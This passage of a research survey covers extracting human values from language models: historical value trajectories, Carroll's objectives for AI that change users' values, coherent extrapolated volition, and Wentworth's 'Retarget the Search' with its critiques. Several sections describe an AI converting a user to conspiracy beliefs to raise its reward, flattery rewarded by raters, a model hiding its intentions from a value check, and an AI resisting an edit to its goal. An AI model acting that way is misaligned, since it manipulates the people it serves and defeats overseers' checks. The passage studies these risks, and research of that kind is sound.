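Daryani and colleagues tested whether four recent models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) could reproduce the historical trajectories of the 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. They gave each model survey questions and asked what share of a country's adults would choose each answer. One version of the prompt named only the country, and another also named the year of a survey. They then placed the models' answers on the map with the same formula they used for the real survey answers.

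When the prompt named only a country, the models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position, missing by an average of 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the model. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map, and the models missed by 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country. But for many countries, an older survey matched the model's answer better than the latest one did. On average, the best-matching survey came 4.5 years before the latest one for Gemini and 7 years before it for Claude, with the other two models in between. Part of this lag may be an artefact, because random errors would sometimes put a model's answer closest to an older survey but could never put it closest to a future one.

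Ten countries moved in a clear direction, and the models typically captured between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of that change. Four countries hardly moved, and every model overstated how far they did. Most countries became more secular and more self-expressive over the period, so a model could look fairly accurate by moving every country steadily in that direction. To test for this, the researchers shuffled each model's steps, comparing, for example, its step for 2005 to 2012 with the country's actual change from 2012 to 2017. If a model's steps reflect when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. It did so for Gemini and, barely, for Claude. It had no significant effect on the other two, and Qwen, which moved countries the furthest, showed no sign of matching the timing of the changes.

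Reversals were the hardest test. Six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) clearly changed course. In seven of the 24 combinations of country and model, the model's trajectory turned sharply at the right survey, but it also covered at least half the real distance in only four of those. Claude's trajectory for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance. A model that smooths out past reversals would probably not predict the next one, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use a model to work out where values are heading.

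The study questioned the models but did not examine their internals. Daryani and colleagues point out that the missing history may still be in the parameters, even if simply telling a model to consider a certain year doesn't retrieve it. No published study seems to have read people's value trajectories from a language model's activations. Researchers could try this with existing tools by recording the activations for "people in Brazil in 2006" and "people in Brazil in 2018", measuring both along a set of value directions, and comparing the resulting path with the surveys. However, the directions would come from texts that people labelled recently, so a direction for "honour" might measure how far the eighteenth century shared the twenty-first century's idea of honour.

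*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses a separate set of word vectors for each decade to trace how writers between 1800 and 2000 viewed subjects such as slavery and democracy. It estimates how far they treated a subject as a moral matter, whether they regarded it as good or bad, and which moral category it fell under. The resulting curves describe what people published, so if opponents of slavery began to publish more, the curve for slavery would move even if nobody had changed their mind.

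### Models of past centuries

Qiu and colleagues built language models to stand in for the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal texts and other documents, the oldest from 1221, and gave two sizes of Llama 3 further training on the texts of one century at a time, producing 18 models. Each model's answers to about 5,000 moral questions yield 19 numbers, so the nine centuries form a path in a 19-dimensional space.

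The researchers then set three tasks for an AI that learns from these simulated people. In PG-Follow, it sees the preferences of each century in turn and has to keep up with them. In PG-Predict, it scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences the simulated people, because its writing becomes their training data. Its score depends on how closely the simulated people then resemble the people of later centuries, which makes this task a small experiment on influenced trajectories.

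Some of the methods Qiu and colleagues tried retrained the AI on the newest preferences, while others extrapolated the trend. Suppose the eighteenth-century model prefers answer A to answer B, which counts as +1, and the nineteenth-century model prefers B, which counts as −1. A straight line through these points gives −3 for the twentieth century, a strong preference for B. On the prediction task, the highest score (31.7) went to a method that followed the latest preferences without extrapolating. The best straight-line method scored 31.3, and the best curve-fitting method scored 30.1. With a different training algorithm, curve fitting beat following the latest preferences by 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and these scores don't settle whether extrapolation helps.

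The historical models are the weak point, as Qiu and colleagues admit that they reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Each began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on a vast amount of modern text, so the thirteenth-century model may be a modern model with some further training on medieval text. Over 99% of the documents are in English. Later work by Daryani and colleagues uses surveys, which are a much firmer standard of comparison, but it covers only about two decades.

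The positions a language model takes also change during training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 contested questions at many points while training them to be assistants. Training a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of that stage. Training the same model on a machine-written dataset instead made it more supportive of immigration. Later training on standard preference data usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers seldom differed in their values, though one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. These shifts don't reflect changes in what people value, so an extractor that gave different results before and after such training would probably be picking up the model's own positions.

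### When an AI changes the values it serves

An AI that affects people's values can make its own task easier by changing them. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a decision process in which the reward function can change:

*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, Θ the set of possible states of the person's mind, and *A* the set of actions open to the AI. *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the mind from θ to θ′. *R*_θ is the reward function the person uses to judge events while in state θ. An influenced trajectory is the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that a particular way of acting produces.

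In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he rates seeing them at −100, but after one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over any period of three steps or more the AI does best by converting him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is best even over a single step, because he approves of the change afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare this second objective to training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply, which can reward flattery.

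They examined eight objectives, each of which gives authority to a different version of the person:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changing the person can pay off |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change passes if it leaves the person content |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early opinions become permanent |
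| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter the course of their values | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Clickbait still works |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
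| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Fixing the reward function at the start can lead an AI to change people, even though it looks like the safe choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although once he is a poet he rates every step at −10. Similarly, if Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, the AI would keep him one, and bring him back if he lost interest.

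The formal description also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Bob's conversion seems sinister, but the same numbers fit a shy man who dreads joining a choir and loves it once he has joined. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts outside the formal model. They assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how one leads to another. A perfect interpretability tool might supply that information, but it wouldn't settle which Bob the AI should serve. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

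Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, because doing nothing always satisfies it. They accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires *D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's state of mind at the end and *D* measures how much the person then regrets what happened. On its own, this limit has the same weakness as the final reward, because the converted Bob regrets nothing. Kanwal and Tran therefore add limits on manipulation and on the distortion of people's beliefs. Someone would have to define manipulation before applying the formula, and people's judgments about manipulation are part of what an extractor would look for.

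### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, aims at the endorsed trajectory. It builds on everyday reasoning about what other people want. If a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Arbital lists three ways to extend this reasoning: imagining that a person knew more facts, had considered more arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. For example, someone who wants revenge on another family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society.

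A simple formal version starts with *m*₀, a model of the person's mind today, and a procedure *E* that adds some knowledge, arguments or self-understanding:

*m*₁ = *E*(*m*₀), *m*₂ = *E*(*m*₁), *m*₃ = *E*(*m*₂), …

The sequence is the endorsed trajectory. If it settles down, the utility function *U*\* of the final mind is the person's extrapolated volition. For a whole population, an AI might act only on comparisons about which nearly everyone's *U*\* agrees. (People may go on disagreeing after reflection, as "Different things inside a model that could be taken for human values" explains.)

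The starting point stays fixed. Arbital explains why with the example of a pill that makes people approve of murder, which wouldn't make murder right. Likewise, an AI that changed people's values would not change *U*\*, which depends on the minds they had before. This removes the incentive to make people easier to please, an advantage over serving whatever they want at the time. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, and it shares Derek's problem. An AI could make people miserable by pursuing what they would want after centuries of reflection that they have not done.

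The result depends heavily on what *E* is allowed to do. A superintelligence might find a rotating pattern of pixels that changes anyone's mind about anything, and such changes should not count. Arbital proposes using people's own standards to distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change minds, but those standards change too. Suppose a woman accepts any argument that moves her opinion by one point on a ten-point scale. Eight such arguments can take her from 1 to 9 with her approval at every step, even though 9 would have horrified her when she was at 1. If her original self has to approve of the final opinion, her views may never change much. Under that rule, the ancient Greeks would still want a glorious death. But she could end up with almost any opinion if each new self only has to approve of the next step.

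The order of the arguments may also matter. Yudkowsky's definition includes what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", which means simulating a culture as well as individuals. Small differences early in a culture's history can have large effects later, and the simulated people would presumably have their own AI systems, whose discoveries nobody can predict. If different runs of *E* led to different values, there would be no single *U*\* to find.

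Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that coherent extrapolated volition requires someone to solve the whole problem of extrapolation first, and that even then the only standard is what idealised people would want, so the AI would lie if they approved of a kind lie. They propose fixed requirements of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, which researchers can check now, with room for different values above that minimum. This proposal is much easier to carry out, but it doesn't extrapolate how values would change, so an accurate, honest and law-abiding system built in a slaveholding society might never have concluded that slavery was wrong.

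### From predicted change to endorsed change

A model can accurately predict how values will change without representing which changes people would endorse, and this is the central difficulty for extraction. A correct forecast of values in 2060 has to include the effects of advertising, war, fashion and AI systems. PG-Predict scores predictions by how close they are to later values, because Qiu and colleagues did not want to assume which direction counts as progress. On a shorter timescale, the same measure would have given a high score to a system that correctly predicted in 1928 what German attitudes would be in 1938.

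One reply is that people's deepest values hardly change, and that apparent moral progress is mostly better information about how to serve them. On this view, slaveholders already valued sympathy and fairness but were wrong about the people they enslaved, often in ways that suited them. A good snapshot of those values, combined with the facts, would then be enough. This probably explains part of moral history, but it fits less well where people knew the facts and cared more about other things, as admirers of a glorious death in battle presumably did.

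Language models may help with the harder cases because people write a great deal about their own changes of mind. They describe leaving a cult, regretting a marriage, or coming to love music they once found unbearable, and they often explain whether the change was for the better. A model that predicts such writing well probably represents the difference between being persuaded and being worn down. Researchers could look for this representation with the usual tools, for example by comparing activations on stories of changes that people later welcomed with activations on stories of changes they later regretted. The result would reflect what present-day writers count as a good reason to change, and researchers would have to exclude stories by people who were manipulated into welcoming the change.

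Writing values down could interfere with how they develop. School grades were meant to measure learning, but they also draw attention to whatever is graded, which may leave less for curiosity or wisdom. A published formula for human values could have the same effect on a much larger scale if AI systems applied it in hiring, medicine and law. People notice that a value is missing partly by running into cases that the existing rules handle badly. If AI systems use the formula to handle those cases smoothly, fewer people will notice what is missing.

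Researchers can test small predictions about how reflection changes people's views. Before a group of citizens spends several weekends hearing evidence about assisted dying or a new water supply, researchers could have a model predict how each member's view will change, then ask the members afterwards whether they endorse the change. They could ask again a year later, when the group's influence has faded. Accurate predictions would show that the model captures something about how ordinary people reflect over weeks or months. Predicting the result of centuries of reflection would require the same patterns to hold for minds and arguments that have never existed, and no experiment with living people could check that.

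## Using an extracted representation: as a goal, a check or a starting point

The most ambitious use for an extracted representation of human values is to make it an AI system's goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth argues that with great interpretability tools, developers could skip complicated training schemes and set the AI's goal directly. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

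### Retarget the Search

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has an internal concept of whatever its developers want it to pursue, such as human values, the user's intentions or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI. Wentworth explains in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that such a process takes in any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. A route planner, for example, can plan journeys to different destinations without being rebuilt for each one.

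If both assumptions hold, developers would take three steps:

1. Find the AI's concept of the thing it should pursue.
2. Find the search process, including the place where it receives its goal.
3. Overwrite that goal with the concept.

Suppose an AI manages the water supply in the town with the old lead pipes by searching for the plan with the highest predicted approval. Developers find that its world model also contains a concept of what the residents care about most, and they change the search to use that concept instead.

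| Plan | Predicted approval | What residents care about |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the cheaper water | 6 | −8 |
| Keep the present water | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the lead pipes, then switch | 2 | 7 |

After the change, the search picks the plan that replaces the pipes first instead of the cheaper water, although the search method and its knowledge of chemistry are the same as before.

Wentworth says this eliminates the inner alignment problem, because developers write the goal in instead of hoping training will instil it. The outer alignment problem remains, since someone still has to choose the concept. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he would prefer a target that leaves room to correct mistakes. He offers the method as a simple baseline for thinking about the problems it leaves open.

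In practice, the process would be messier than three steps. Developers might have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts and reset it repeatedly during training, while the search is only partly formed, so that the AI doesn't become competent at pursuing something else. They would also need experiments to learn which targets the AI's concepts can express. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" is more likely to be expressible than "human values". He gives no reason, but one may be that an assistant has to work out what its user wants in every conversation and seldom needs an overall account of what people value. If he is right, something other than values may be easiest to extract. User intention would be a poor goal whenever the user intends harm.

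Wentworth adds that if either assumption fails, a number of the complicated schemes he wants to skip will probably work less well too, and that an AI without a general search process may not be very dangerous. But if only the other assumption fails, the AI would search well while describing the world in concepts unlike ours. It would be dangerous, and developers would have nothing suitable to point it at.

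Retargeting is still the final step in the 2025 update of *The Plan*. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice of target open until researchers can see what concepts an AI has.

### Three variants

Three related proposals differ in what people build and what they find inside the AI. Three participants in a research training programme wrote the first, *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), under Wentworth's supervision. Thane Ruthenis proposed decoding an AI's whole world model. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns as the brain does, proposed attaching value to a single concept.

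| Proposal | What people find inside the AI | What does the planning |
|---|---|---|
| Retarget the Search | A concept and a search process | The AI's own learned search |
| *Finding Goals in the World Model* | One person, whose goals a formula then infers | A search that programmers write |
| Ruthenis | The whole world model | The original AI after more training, a new system, or a search that programmers write |
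| Byrnes | One concept | The AI's own planning, guided by the value attached to the concept |

In *Finding Goals in the World Model*, the programmers train a world model only to predict observations. One program, the "Agentometer", looks through the model for things that behave like agents, and another picks out the operator, the person the AI should serve. Together they estimate the operator's policy, or what she would do in every situation. A "Utiliscope" then infers her utility function from the policy. Once the inference is good enough, the programmers attach a search that chooses the actions whose predicted results have the highest utility.

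The Utiliscope prefers utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at maximising. In its basic form, the plausibility of a utility function *U* is proportional to:

2^(−*K*) / *p*

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*, and *p* is the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as the operator, judged by *U*. With invented numbers for the nurse from earlier sections, four explanations of her behaviour might compare like this:

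| What she wants | *K* | *p* | 2^(−*K*) / *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are comfortable and well informed | 20 | 2^(−30) | 1,024 |
| Patients who are miserable and misled | 21 | about 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| To do exactly what she does at every moment | 200 | 2^(−200) | 1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite, and a commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* asked how the proposal avoids this problem. The reply was that the formula also assumes people are fairly intelligent, which rules out interpreting the nurse as someone who wants misery and constantly fails to cause it. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said an AI would need, and it will sometimes be wrong. A compulsive gambler who wants to keep his savings does worse at that than most random policies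 would, so the formula would tend to assign him the goal of gambling. The three researchers hope that low intelligence will explain most such behaviour better than strange goals would, but they admit that people may score very low by any utility function they themselves would endorse.

Finding the operator is harder than scoring her. Nobody knows how to list the separate computations inside a neural network, and the Agentometer might rate chess programs, thermometers or evolution above people, because they seem to pursue simpler goals more competently. The researchers tested the formula only on a tiny example, and they soon had doubts about the rest of the plan too. One came to see inner misalignment as the plan's main problem, because the world model and the shortcuts that speed up the search could develop goals of their own. Another concluded that powerful AI would probably learn its search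 as part of a single network, so a search written by hand would not be competitive.

Another comment raises a problem for any utility function copied out of a model and then left fixed. In a simplified version of the example, an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that people would like to spend their lives in a blissful coma and a 40% chance that they would hate it. The coma scores 100 if they like it and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone scores 0. Inducing the coma at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, because the AI would go ahead only if they said yes. But an AI with a fixed function keeps scoring the coma at 20 whatever they answer, so it calculates that asking is worth only 0.6 × 20 = 12 and induces the coma without asking. The commenter hopes to avoid this by making the AI's goal a concept in its world model, which would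 keep changing as the AI learned what people want.

Ruthenis thinks that decoding the world model alone would be enough, even if the AI's plans and goals remained unreadable. He also expects it to be easier. Many parts of an AI have to use the world model, so its concepts should share a consistent format, and researchers who worked out that format could read all of them at once. He sees no similar reason for heuristics and goals to share a format. Once the world model was decoded, developers could train the AI further on a target defined in the world model's concepts. They could also discard the rest of the AI and train a new system on the world model, which would remove any bad goals the original had formed, or they could write a search by hand that uses the world model.

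The evidence that present models have a single, consistently organised world model is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model answered questions about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis replies that researchers may not yet know how to look for a unified world model, or that models may need one only once they are more capable. If he is wrong, a concept such as cruelty could exist in several partial copies, and connecting a system to one would leave out the others.

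Ruthenis also allows targets other than human values. If people's values are too confused to have a definite representation, an AI might still represent the process by which people try to work them out, and developers could ask it to help complete that process. That target is closer to the endorsed trajectory of people's values than to a snapshot of them. Developers could also use the world model to answer questions, without giving any system a goal.

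Byrnes starts from how people come to care about things. Suppose someone you admire says that the moon is wonderful. You might start to collect pictures of it, look up more often and object if anyone planned to blow it up. In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a value, which is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. Raising the value of one concept therefore changes how much a person values every plan that involves it.

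He suggests doing the same to an AI with the concept of human flourishing. Developers would let the AI learn about the world, perhaps from videos, and record its activations when somebody mentions human flourishing. They would check that they had found the concept itself and not "a person saying these words in a video". They would then give the concept a very high value, say 100, and set everything else to 0. The AI would place no value on recharging its batteries as an end in itself, but the thought of recharging them to help people flourish would score 50 if the two parts of the thought had equal weight.

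Byrnes doubts that a real AI could function on such reasoning alone, so it would also have to value useful steps somewhat for their own sake. One of those steps might then compete with flourishing. The AI would also have to understand the concept before it became able and willing to resist the edit. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

He chose human flourishing because people discuss it often enough for developers to find examples without relying on the AI's own behaviour. The user's intention should also be relatively easy to find, since users can say whether the AI has understood them. Coherent extrapolated volition is so abstract that he couldn't say which real situations match it, and he doubts that an AI could either. For a concept like "I am being helpful and corrigible", developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely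 helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would look the same from outside.

### Whether there is a general search to retarget

In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts that important AI systems will contain a retargetable search. He regards the idea as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments for it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of the work is then deciding which plans to consider.

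A system that pursued approval throughout its training might never propose replacing the town's water pipes, because residents would dislike the disruption. Retargeting its search would then make it choose between the two remaining plans and keep the present water, which would avoid the harm but miss the best plan.

Wentworth replied that search can work without listing plans and comparing them. Someone planning a trip to the shops usually looks for a free hour first, because free hours are scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever she will be. She rules out thousands of plans without considering any individually. Dropping a constraint can also produce useful heuristics automatically. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a helpful guide for any choice of exit. Wentworth expects many heuristics to depend on the environment rather than on the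 goal, so retargeting would leave them intact.

The two then found that they had been imagining different kinds of system. Shah had in mind a system that is one big search with a fixed goal, which training should fill with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth meant a system that calls a search process repeatedly for different subproblems. He would retarget only the outermost call, which serves the overall goal, and leave the others alone. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expects real systems to be more specialised, with search playing a smaller role.

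People show that a general ability to plan can serve very different goals. Wentworth's example is a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to prototype an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Ruthenis added that agents keep facing situations for which they couldn't have memorised answers, which should favour general search in AI as well. These arguments partly persuaded Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training doesn't select for search. In a comment on *What's General-Purpose Search*, he wrote that recursion makes search even more likely, but only in networks that can loop, which excluded the transformers of 2022. Models that write out their reasoning and read it back have since overcome much of that limitation.

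Vendrov still rejected one of Wentworth's arguments, that training favours compact algorithms such as search. He said that if it did, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth of its size or less, but that in practice models lost much of their ability when shrunk by about half.

There is little direct evidence either way. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that researchers know some search algorithms but not what the more general kind inside a network would look like. *Searching for Goals* describes a test of the idea on a small agent in a toy environment. Changing the agent's goal information partly redirected its goal-dependent reflexes, but the agent seemed to have no long-range reasoning to retarget. An agent that small may never have needed any, so the result is weak evidence about systems that work on a task for days.

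Users can give those systems a different task by changing the prompt, which shows that the systems' abilities can serve many goals. But a prompt only adds a request, and other goals the model learned in training may also affect its response. Retargeting would have to change how the model responds to every request.

### The cost of changing the goal

Even if the search can be retargeted, the resulting system may be much less capable than one trained for its goal from the beginning. A commenter uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. If someone gave it a goal about the number of its pawns, the search would still run, but its rules for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

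Specialised methods can be faster by enormous factors. Shuffling ten cards at random until they happen to be in order takes 10! = 3,628,800 shuffles on average, while a good sorting method needs about 25 comparisons. If retargeting to human values slowed a system down by even a small part of such a factor, systems with easier goals might outcompete the safe one. The commenter adds that a retargeted AI would have an alignment problem of its own. Like people, it would build specialised tools, and it would find it much easier to make tools that improve something measurable than tools that serve human values.

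Wentworth replied that narrowly specialised systems won't be generally intelligent, and that he expects most of the danger to come from general ones. Another participant thought a loss of efficiency was acceptable because developers with such good interpretability tools could probably retarget all the relevant AIs. That might be right if a few cooperative companies had the most capable systems, but it would be much less reassuring if even one competitor preferred the faster version.

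### Whether a mind has a place for a goal

A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* makes a more basic objection, that values are spread throughout a mind in drives, habits, principles and ways of reconciling them. If there is no single place where a goal is stored, giving a mind precise new values may be about as hard as writing a new mind.

The commenter imagines a clever person who will live alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of food, and asks whether a small change to her brain could make her spend much of that time on one particular problem in number theory. Sooner or later she would ask why she was working on it. Stopping her from asking that kind of question would probably ruin her chances, since solving a hard problem requires asking freely which questions are worth pursuing. False memories of a promised reward might keep her working, but someone who could make such a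 reward convincing could usually just offer a real one. Making her fascinated by the problem might work if she were already close to fascinated, as Andrew Wiles was by Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would be unlikely to work if she had never studied mathematics.

The commenter accepts that people can take up an arbitrary puzzle for ten minutes, and expects the first general AIs to be able to do so too. But the commenter thinks supporters of retargeting are wrong to infer from this ability that there is a permanent slot for an ultimate goal.

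The best reply in the discussion starts from the same ability. You can ask yourself what you would do if you had completely different goals, and come up with plans nearly as good as your real ones. A detective can plan a burglary without wanting to steal anything. If an edit could start that kind of reasoning and keep it running indefinitely, it would already direct a great deal of intelligence at a chosen goal. General agents also constantly redirect their own planning, because they solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones.

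After several hours of thought, the first commenter became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if perhaps a tenth of the person's full effort would be enough. Repeated edits over the 50 years seemed more promising to the commenter than a single one. The commenter still considered human values a much harder target, because the edit would have to survive everything the AI later learned and every change it made to itself.

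The objection convinces me not to expect a trained network to have a separate place where a goal can be inserted, though it doesn't rule one out. It is weaker against the variants in which programmers write the search, because they can build in a place for the goal. But they would have to make the system competitive with networks trained as a whole, and one of the researchers who proposed such a system came to doubt that they could.

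### Pointing at a fuzzy concept

A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Suppose that in 1850 someone had built a machine with the medical knowledge of the time and told it to protect people from bad air, which many doctors blamed for cholera. For a while it would have done well by clearing away sewage. Once it learned about germs, its instructions wouldn't have determined whether "bad air" meant air that smells, air that carries germs, or whatever causes cholera, which is mostly dirty water.

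"Human flourishing" could split in the same way. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that prevents people from changing themselves radically, because the result would no longer quite match "human". He admits that his plan gives developers no control over how the AI resolves such cases. (The next section, "How accurate and robust the extraction would have to be", discusses changes of this kind.)

Developers could include the target in training from the beginning, so that the AI's concept of it becomes more precise as its other abilities grow. But they would need a good specification of the target, which extraction was supposed to provide. A rough extraction might still be enough to start with if people kept correcting it.

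### Using it as a check

Most of these difficulties disappear if people use the extracted representation to check a system's plans rather than as its goal. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, ten of which would do serious harm that a busy reader would miss. An extracted value function that recognises 80% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag eight of the ten and about 50 others. People could then study about 58 plans closely instead of skimming 1,000. Even a mediocre function would therefore help, though it couldn't be the only safeguard, because two harmful plans would still get through.

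A function with a given error rate would be much more dangerous as a goal than as a check, because the AI would search for plans that the function scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Developers can easily lose the advantage of using it as a check. If they train the AI to propose plans that pass, or keep asking for new plans until one passes, the check gradually becomes a goal.

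The choice of source model also matters. A function extracted from the model that made the plans may share that model's blind spots, and a model that hid its intentions might also hide them from the check. An older model is less likely to have that problem but may not understand the plans. Using functions from both models and examining where they disagree would probably be better than relying on either alone.

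Another reason Shah preferred more complicated schemes is that they still benefit from imperfect interpretability tools. In a debate, for instance, where two AIs argue in front of a human judge, one AI could point out that the other's activations show it thinking about how to make pathogens. Such partial evidence is useful for a check but not for retargeting.

Researchers could also check a goal without replacing it. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggests that if researchers could find an AI's search process and read its target, they could restart training with different settings whenever the target was wrong. Retraining a large model is expensive, but the target might settle early enough that they wouldn't have to finish each run. Checking the goal requires less precise tools than rewriting it, though each restart adds another chance that training will produce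 a target that looks right but isn't.

The same approach could help examine a reward model, a program that imitates human raters and supplies the rewards in training. Researchers would score thousands of replies with both the reward model and the extracted function, then read the replies where the scores differ most. If a flattering reply gets 9 out of 10 from the reward model and 3 from the extracted function, someone should look at what the raters were rewarding. The difference alone wouldn't show which score was better. If the extracted function had picked up predicted approval, both scores for the flattering reply might be high, and nobody would notice the problem.

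Researchers can compare two models by comparing the scores that each model's extracted function gives to the same 500 cases. They can't subtract one model's honesty direction from the other's, because the coordinates of one network's activations don't have the same meaning in another's. They could compare scores in this way before and after a company updates its chatbot. If 490 scores stayed roughly the same and the ten that changed all concerned privacy, the company would know to examine how the chatbot handles privacy before releasing the update.

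### A starting point that is already written down

Theorists could also treat the representation as a first draft of a moral theory. Unlike most moral theories stated in words, a function gives an answer for any case one can describe to it. Suppose it weighs honesty at 0.4 and kindness at 0.6. When the man with dementia asks about his late wife, a comforting lie scores 0 for honesty and 9 for kindness, for a weighted total of 5.4. The gentle truth scores 8 and 3, for a total of 5.0. An ethicist who thinks the truth is better could change both weights to 0.5, which would give the lie 4.5 and the truth 5.5.

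The ethicist would then have to check what else had changed. The new weights might also favour telling a nervous bride that her dress doesn't suit her, and she might decide that the two cases should be treated differently, perhaps because the man asked a sincere question and the bride wanted encouragement. Philosophers already move back and forth between principles and cases like this. An extracted function would let them see the effects on thousands of cases at once, including many they would never have thought of.

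One argument for starting from an extracted representation instead of from nothing is that researchers need to supply less information. Suppose they have a dictionary of 65,536 labelled concepts from a model, and one of them is the concept they want. Since 65,536 = 2^16, they can specify it with 16 bits, the answers to 16 yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining candidates. Describing a direction from scratch in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with 8 bits for each number, takes 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits. The 16 bits are enough because training has already produced the representation they select.

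In practice, people would give the answers, and they make mistakes. If 10% of their answers are wrong, each answer carries only about 0.53 bits of information, so identifying the concept takes at least 30 answers instead of 16. That is still far fewer than the examples needed to teach a machine a moral concept from scratch.

If the right concept isn't in the dictionary, researchers have to build it from others. Plato supposedly defined a human being as a featherless biped, until Diogenes brought him a plucked chicken. Defining a human as "featherless", "biped" and "not a chicken" takes 3 × 16 = 48 bits, plus a few to say how the concepts combine, but this definition still wrongly includes a plucked goose. A weighted combination of ten values with 8 bits for each weight takes 10 × (16 + 8) = 240 bits. This is also short, provided that a weighted sum is the right form and the dictionary contains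 all ten values. If the dictionary's concepts are unlike human ones, the list of exceptions like "not a chicken" could become longer than a description from scratch.

A short address also doesn't make it easier to choose the right concept over a similar one. The address of "what people would approve of" is 16 bits long too, and only cases like the town's water distinguish that concept from "what people value".

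## How accurate and robust the extraction would have to be

A value function that agrees with careful human judgment on 95 plans out of 100 could be a great help to someone who reads its verdicts. The same function could be a disaster as the goal of a planner that searches until it finds one of the other five. How good interpretability has to be therefore depends on the use, but every use needs some measure of four things:

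- The representation is complete, so it leaves out nothing people value that bears on the decision.
- The model uses it when it works out what people would praise or condemn, and doesn't rely on something else that happens to give the same answers.
- It stays valid on unfamiliar inputs, including plans unlike anything in the texts that researchers used to find it.
- People can verify it without already having a correct account of human values.

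### What present tools leave out

Sparse autoencoders matter most for completeness, because they can find values that nobody thought to label. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so it is hard to tell which ones the autoencoders miss. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, added up about 20 of them at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover the directions from the sums.

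In the more realistic of the two versions, some features appeared up to 20,000 times as often as others. All four autoencoders rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. People write about promises to the dead far less often than about money or safety, so an inventory of values made this way would probably miss the duty to keep such promises.

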